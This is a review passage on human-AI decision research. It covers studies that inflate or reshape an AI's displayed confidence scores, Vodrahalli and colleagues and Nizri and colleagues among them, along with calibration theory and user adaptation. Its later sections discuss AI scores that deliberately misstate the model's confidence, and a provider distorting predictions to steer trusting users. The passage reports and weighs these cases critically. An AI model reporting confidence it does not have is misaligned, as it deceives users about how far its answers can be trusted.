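A system that prompts users to trust the AI more or less would bring back the original problem if it estimated the AI's trustworthiness from the AI's own scores. Suppose the AI gives 80% confidence scores to answers that are right 60% of the time, and a user is right 70% of the time. The system would not warn the user against following the AI, because 80% is higher than 70%. If the user rightly kept their own answer, it would prompt them to trust the AI more.

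## When a deliberately distorted score improves decisions

A developer who knows that an AI's confidence scores are wrong would normally adjust them to match its accuracy. This works only if people interpret accurate scores correctly, and they often don't. Some give too much weight to their own judgement, as in the dot-motion study by Zonca and colleagues. People also tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are, and low ones as higher. If these errors are predictable, a score distorted in the opposite direction might lead to better decisions than an accurate one.

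### Inflating the AI's confidence

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, built a model of how people respond to advice and used it to choose which confidence scores to display.

The study used four tasks, each with 32 two-option questions: naming the period of a painting, naming the US city in a photo, spotting sarcasm in Reddit comments, and guessing a person's income level from census data. Participants answered by placing a pointer on a slider, where each end stood for one of the answers and the middle meant having no idea. The AI's advice then appeared as a mark on the same slider, and participants could move their pointer. They got no feedback on individual questions.

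The "AI" was the average of the answers an earlier group of people had given without advice. Its expected calibration error was 0.074, so its scores were roughly calibrated.

From about 7,900 answers by 246 people, the researchers fitted a model with two stages:

1. Activation: does the person change their response at all after seeing the advice? This happened about half the time, from 35% on sarcasm to 56% on city photos.
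2. Integration: if the person does change it, how far do they move the pointer?

Each stage is a small neural network that takes as input the person's confidence, the AI's confidence, whether the two agree, and facts about the person such as age, education and opinion of AI. The activation network had an AUC of 0.81 on people it hadn't trained on, and the integration network explained 73% of the variation in how far people moved.

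The researchers then looked for a way to change the displayed scores that would make the model's simulated people as accurate as possible. They limited themselves to one formula:

$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A| + \beta)}}$$

A is the log-odds of the AI's original probability for one of the two answers, so it is positive if the AI favours that answer and negative if it favours the other. With α = 1 and β = 0, the score is unchanged. A higher α stretches the scores towards the extremes, much as a low temperature does in temperature scaling, and β sets a minimum confidence. With α = 1 and β = 1, for instance, the AI still recommends the same answer, but a score of 60% becomes 80%, 75% becomes 89%, 90% becomes 96%, and no score falls below 73%.

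The best-fitting β was large, so the AI displayed substantial confidence even when it was almost undecided. Vodrahalli and colleagues take this to mean that advice does little to help people unless it is confident enough to make them reconsider.

New US participants, 50 per task, were randomly shown either the original or the inflated scores. Accuracy and confidence improved more with the inflated scores on nearly all the tasks. The same formula was then used, without refitting, on 50 people in the UK for each of two tasks.

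| Inflated minus original scores, UK participants | Art | Cities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final accuracy (points) | +8.5 | +1.7 |
| Confidence in the right answer (scale from −1 to 1) | +0.150 | +0.140 |
| Share of responses that people changed (points) | +10.1 | +16.9 |

With only about 25 people per version of each task, the individual accuracy figures are imprecise. In the combined US and UK data, the accuracy gain is statistically significant (p = 0.009), and the confidence gain is much more so. But the confidence measure is a poor guide to decision quality because it adds a person's confidence when they are right and subtracts it when they are wrong. Anyone who is right more than half the time can therefore raise their score just by reporting more confidence.

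In another test with the paintings, some participants saw the same confidence score with every piece of advice, so they couldn't use the scores to tell which answers to doubt.

| Advice shown | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original scores | 25 | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Inflated scores | 28 | 69.9% | 82.7% |
| Always moderate confidence | 23 | 63.2% | 79.8% |
| Always high confidence | 24 | 70.3% | 81.5% |

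Because the groups started from different levels, Vodrahalli and colleagues also compared people whose first responses were similar. In that comparison, accuracy rose by 29.1 points with constant high confidence, 28.5 with the inflated scores, and 19.0 with the original scores. Most of the benefit on this task therefore seems to have come from getting people to follow the AI more often, whichever answer it gave.

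### Why inflation helped

People ended up less accurate than the AI on all four tasks.

| Task | People alone | People after original advice | AI alone | How often the AI is right when the two disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Art | 64% | 76% | 90% | 84% |
| Cities | 71% | 77% | 88% | 74% |
| Census | 70% | 74% | 78% | 60% |
| Sarcasm | 73% | 76% | 78% | 57% |

(The last column is a calculation that assumes the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The advice in the second column included a little random noise, which the later tests left out.)

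People who take the AI's answer in ten more disagreements gain about seven correct answers on the art task and about one and a half on the sarcasm task. People who are as accurate as the AI gain nothing on average, and those who are more accurate lose, as the threshold model predicts for strong users. The researchers saw larger improvements on art and cities than on the other two tasks, and their simulations predicted a gain of 0.7 points for an AI with 75% accuracy and 3.1 points for one with 85%. They acknowledge that the AI was generally better than the participants and that they didn't test experts.

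This also explains most of the apparent conflict with the city-photo experiment by Li and colleagues, where overconfidence did harm. Their AI was only about five points more accurate than people alone, so people had little to gain from following it more often.

The art participants may have had other reasons to underuse the advice. In the first round of data collection, they read that the AI was about 80% accurate. If the test groups read the same figure, it understated the art adviser's accuracy by ten percentage points, and the inflated scores partly made up for that. The adviser's original scores may also have been too low, because a few dissenters pull a crowd's average towards the middle of the slider even on questions where the majority is nearly always right. Some of the inflation could therefore have been ordinary recalibration.

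Vodrahalli and colleagues also worked out when a false confidence score helps someone who follows a simple rule. Suppose a person is rightly 70% sure of their answer but accepts advice only if its confidence is more than ten points above their own. If the AI is 75% likely to be right, the person should take its advice, but they will reject it if shown the true score. Showing 81% leads them to accept the better answer. If the AI is only 65% likely to be right, the score should stay at 65%, because raising it enough to persuade the person would make the decision worse. The same analysis recommends underconfident scores for people who underrate their own answers.

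### Scores adjusted for how people read probabilities

Nizri and colleagues based their distortion on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. One part of it is a formula for how large a probability p feels:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

The parameter γ sets the strength of the distortion, and γ = 1 means no distortion. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, an international survey's estimate for the United States. At that value, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. Their idea is to run the formula backwards, so that the number on the screen feels like the true one. For a score to feel like 80%, the screen should show about 91%.

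The backwards formula has no simple exact form, so they used an approximation:

$$w^{-1}(p) \approx \frac{p^{1/\gamma}}{\left(p^{1/\gamma} + (1-p)^{1/\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

The adjustment is accurate for low and middling probabilities but too high for high ones. It turns 80% into 94%, and anything between about 91% and 100% into slightly more than 100%. Those values were presumably capped at 100%. The adjusted scores were therefore more extreme than the theory calls for.

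The tasks were the rain forecasts and loan applications described earlier. Recalibration removed about nine-tenths of the ECE of both networks (for loans, it fell from 0.064 to 0.006). Each participant judged 20 cases and learned the outcome of each one. There were 30 people per version in the rain task and 35 in the loan task, and they saw one of five versions:

- the original scores
- the recalibrated scores
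- the recalibrated scores, adjusted with prospect theory
- the original scores, adjusted with prospect theory
- adjusted scores like those in the third version, but with outcomes chosen at random

For each participant, the researchers calculated the correlation between the model's predictions and the participant's ratings of how likely they were to cancel the outing or approve the loan. Recalibration alone barely changed this correlation, raising it slightly for rain and lowering it slightly for loans. Scores that were both recalibrated and adjusted had the highest correlation in both tasks. It was significantly higher than for every other version, except the adjusted original scores in the loan task. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly, except that participants trusted the version with random outcomes less.

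Nizri and colleagues describe this as an improvement in decision-making, but the correlation measures agreement with the model. A loan officer should agree closely with the model unless they have useful information about the borrower that it lacks, in which case they should sometimes depart from it. Bonuses in the loan task could have shown whether decisions improved, because participants earned up to ten cents for a right decision and lost up to ten for a wrong one. However, the paper gives only the average bonus over all five versions, $0.31.

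The correlation can also rise without any change in how people think, because the adjustment spreads most scores out towards 0% and 100%. If people's ratings follow the scores with some random scatter, the same amount of scatter lowers the correlation less when the scores are further apart. Someone who cancels the picnic at 95% and keeps it at 5% will look more consistent than someone who gets forecasts of 70% and 30%, though both may be using the forecasts in the same way.

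### Matching the AI's confidence to the user's

Calibration alone can also be insufficient for people who read probabilities perfectly. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, call a user rational if higher confidence, whether the AI's or their own, never makes them less inclined to act. They prove that in some situations no such user can make the best decisions, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence is a sensible guide.

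Suppose a loan officer should lend whenever the borrower is more likely than not to repay. The AI gives each borrower a 40% or 60% chance of repaying, and the officer is either doubtful or confident. The four combinations are equally common, and the table shows how often borrowers repay in each.

| | Officer doubtful | Officer confident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI says 40% | 60% | 20% |
| AI says 60% | 20% | 100% |

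The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 40% of the borrowers it scores at 40% repay, and 60% of those it scores at 60% do. The officer's confidence is informative too, because 40% of the borrowers she doubts repay and 60% of those she feels confident about do. The best policy is to lend when she and the AI are both favourable or both doubtful, which is right 80% of the time. But that means lending to a borrower they both doubt while refusing others whom one of them rates higher. An officer who won't do that can do no better than lend only when both are favourable, which is right 75% of the time.

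The example is contrived, but the cause is common, because users often know things that the AI doesn't.

The remedy is to make the two kinds of confidence fit together, which the researchers call alignment. Their measure of how badly they fit is the maximum alignment error:

$$\text{maximum alignment error} = \max_{a \le a',\; h \le h'} \bigl[\, r(a,h) - r(a',h') \,\bigr]$$

Here r(a, h) is how often the outcome, such as repayment, occurs when the AI's confidence in it is a and the user's is h. The formula compares every pair of groups where neither the AI nor the user is more confident about the first than about the second. The error is the largest amount by which the outcome is more common in the first group. In the loan example the error is 0.40, the difference between the 60% cell and either 20% cell. If the error is zero, a rational user can make the best decisions.

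One way to reduce the error is to calibrate the scores separately for each level of the user's confidence, a form of multicalibration. The doubtful officer would then see 60% where she used to see 40%, and 20% where she used to see 60%. Following those numbers would make her right 80% of the time. The AI needs her confidence level before it shows its score, which isn't how current systems work. Unlike the inflated scores, each new score matches how often such borrowers repay.

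The 2023 paper tested the theory on 15,063 answers from 471 US participants, using data published by Vodrahalli's group. The AI's confidence aligned best with people's own confidence on the city photos, the only one of the four tasks where people with AI advice had a higher AUC than the AI alone. With just four tasks that differ in many ways, this evidence is only suggestive, as the researchers acknowledge.

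Their card-game experiment, described earlier, tested the idea directly by varying which cards people saw, which changed how well people's own confidence fitted the AI's.

| Cards shown to participants | Maximum alignment error | Measured ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading about whether the AI's score was too high or too low | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Unbiased | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Hinting at whether the AI's score was too high or too low | 0.10 | 0.090 |
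| Misleading, but with realigned AI scores | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The first group had a lower ECE than the next two, yet it switched to better guesses at least 15 points less often. Its one small advantage was that people who started with the better guess kept it one or two points more often.

However, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez couldn't change the cards without also changing what participants knew. A perfect reader of the cards alone would have been right between 68.5% and 73.9% of the time, depending on the group. Comparing the fourth group with the first is a cleaner test, because both saw the same kind of cards and only the AI's scores differed. The researchers realigned those scores using data from another 302 people, which produced the gain of only about two points mentioned earlier. The evidence for this gain was strong among people who started with the better guess and weak among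 the rest. The researchers expect a larger effect from a more precise realignment.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* uses this theory to explain why calibrated scores did no better than distorted ones in the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues. The theory can explain why calibration wasn't enough, but probably not why inflation helped, because the alignment error depends only on the order of the AI's scores, and the inflation formula doesn't change that order. The simpler explanation is that people were ignoring an AI that was much better than they were.

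### Users adapt

An inflated score improves decisions only while people interpret it as they would an ordinary score. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that their participants did not change over the 32 questions, and they mention this as a limitation because people may adapt to the AI. Their participants got no feedback, so they had little chance to adapt. People in Li and Steyvers's dot experiment got feedback after every answer and learned to correct for overconfident scores within 50 trials.

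Once users have learned to discount the scores, the developer gains nothing from inflating them but can't easily stop, because uninflated scores would look too low. Inflating them further works only briefly, because the scores reach the 100% limit and stop distinguishing good answers from doubtful ones.

Weather forecasting is a long-running case of shaded probabilities, though without an AI. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 14 months of forecasts from the US channel's website with the rain that fell at 42 places. When the site gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. Forecasts from 40% to 90% were about right.

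Sources disagree about why commercial forecasts are biased towards rain. A passage on Econlib, an economics website, says the bias is probably deliberate and contrasts these forecasts with the well-calibrated ones from the government's National Weather Service. Bickel and Kim suggest that the bias came from The Weather Channel's forecasting process, in which forecasters edited the description of the weather, such as "partly cloudy", and software then adjusted the probability to fit.

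Overstating a low chance of rain adds to readers' own overestimate if Nizri and colleagues are right about how people read probabilities. By their formula, a stated 20% feels like 25%, so a reader would feel a 25% risk on days when the real risk is 5.5%. The inflated forecast might still suit someone who would much rather carry an umbrella for nothing than get wet, but that person could just as well take one when the forecast said 5%.

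Inflated scores may also change how people judge without the AI. In *As Confidence Aligns*, people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's and partly stayed there after they stopped using it. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* tested scores that were too cautious. Its 300 novice participants practised judging whether white blood cells were cancerous with an AI that was right about 94% of the time, then worked alone. Over 80% of the recalibrated AI's scores were either at most 10% or at least 90%, as they should be for such an accurate model, while the original, overly cautious scores were much less extreme.

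People who had practised with the cautious scores became less extreme in their own confidence, and their calibration error fell by about a third (from 0.063 to 0.041 on a squared scale). It didn't improve for those who saw recalibrated scores or no scores. The cautious group got no better than the others at telling which cells were difficult, so they had picked up a general level of caution. Novices who were right about 70% of the time were better off imitating that caution than the near-certainty of an expert machine. The researchers point out that inflated scores may therefore be best for a joint decision now but worst for the person's own judgement later.

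### One distortion does not fit everyone

Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted a single α and β for everybody. They argue that the method could work in practice with an accurate enough model of the user, and that a perfect model of one person would allow an exact correction for that person's biases. Their own model is some way from perfect. It was also fitted to people who were worse than the AI, so the values include no safeguard for an expert who is better.

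For some users the right distortion goes the other way. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a mathematical analysis, considers people who double-count evidence they share with the AI. When the AI is too weak to make up for this, they do better if they trust it less than its accuracy warrants. With a stronger AI, they benefit from trusting it more. A developer would therefore need to know how much the user's information overlaps with the AI's before deciding whether to raise or lower the score.

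Adjusting for how people perceive probabilities has a similar weakness. Nizri and colleagues took their γ from a general survey and plan to test values fitted to the task. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) attributes the distortion partly to how the brain encodes probabilities, which is stable, and partly to expectations, which change with the environment. If this is right, people who mostly see scores above 90% will come to read them differently from people who see the whole range, and a correction that suits one group will be wrong for the other.

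*Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (2024) re-examines an experiment in which software chose its explanations to steer people towards better decisions. This helped people who followed the hints, but some people who trusted the AI too little chose the opposite of what it suggested.

Inflation also raises the confidence scores on the AI's wrong answers, which made up one in ten of its answers on the paintings. Confidently wrong answers are the most harmful to people who would otherwise have been right. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that where mistakes do serious harm, a developer could choose α and β with a different penalty for errors, but they didn't test this.

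### Is it misleading?

An AI that reports 90% confidence when its estimate is 75% gives the user false information, even if the user makes better decisions as a result. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the AI in their experiments can mislead the user. They write that they aimed to show the importance of modelling people when designing AI, and that their methods are "not currently suitable for practical use."

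The approach of Nizri and colleagues suggests a defence of distorted scores, though they don't make it in these terms. If the true probability is 80% and a displayed 91% makes it feel like 80% to the reader, the reader ends up with an accurate belief that an honest 80% wouldn't have given them. But this holds only for a quick impression. When people copy scores into reports, compare them between systems, multiply them by costs, or pass them to a colleague, they use the 91% literally.

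Who chooses the distortion also matters. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) models a provider who can distort predictions, up to a fixed calibration error, to influence a trusting user's action for the provider's own benefit. A rule that allowed a certain amount of miscalibration to help users would also let providers use the same amount to help themselves, and nobody could tell the difference from the scores alone.

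*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* concludes that its results do "not license covertly misreporting model uncertainty". To keep the benefits of an altered signal, it proposes that the calibrated probability stay available to the user and that the altered signal be separate, with a stated purpose and some oversight. Srinivasan and Thomason similarly recommend telling users when an assistant is tracking their trust and adapting to it.

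Participants in these studies weren't told that the scores were inflated, so the results don't show whether a distortion still works once users know about it. When Li and colleagues told people that their AI was overconfident, people followed it much less, including when it was right. An openly inflated score could easily lead to worse decisions than an undistorted one.

Accurate numbers may produce some of the same gains. The art participants could have read that the AI was right on 90% of paintings and people like them on 64%, which addresses the reason they were underusing it. Another option is to change the format of the score. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), recalibrating the AI's percentages made little difference to how people used them. With the same calibrated confidence shown as a frequency, participants switched to the AI's answer more often when the AI was more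 confident, although they didn't find frequencies any easier to understand.
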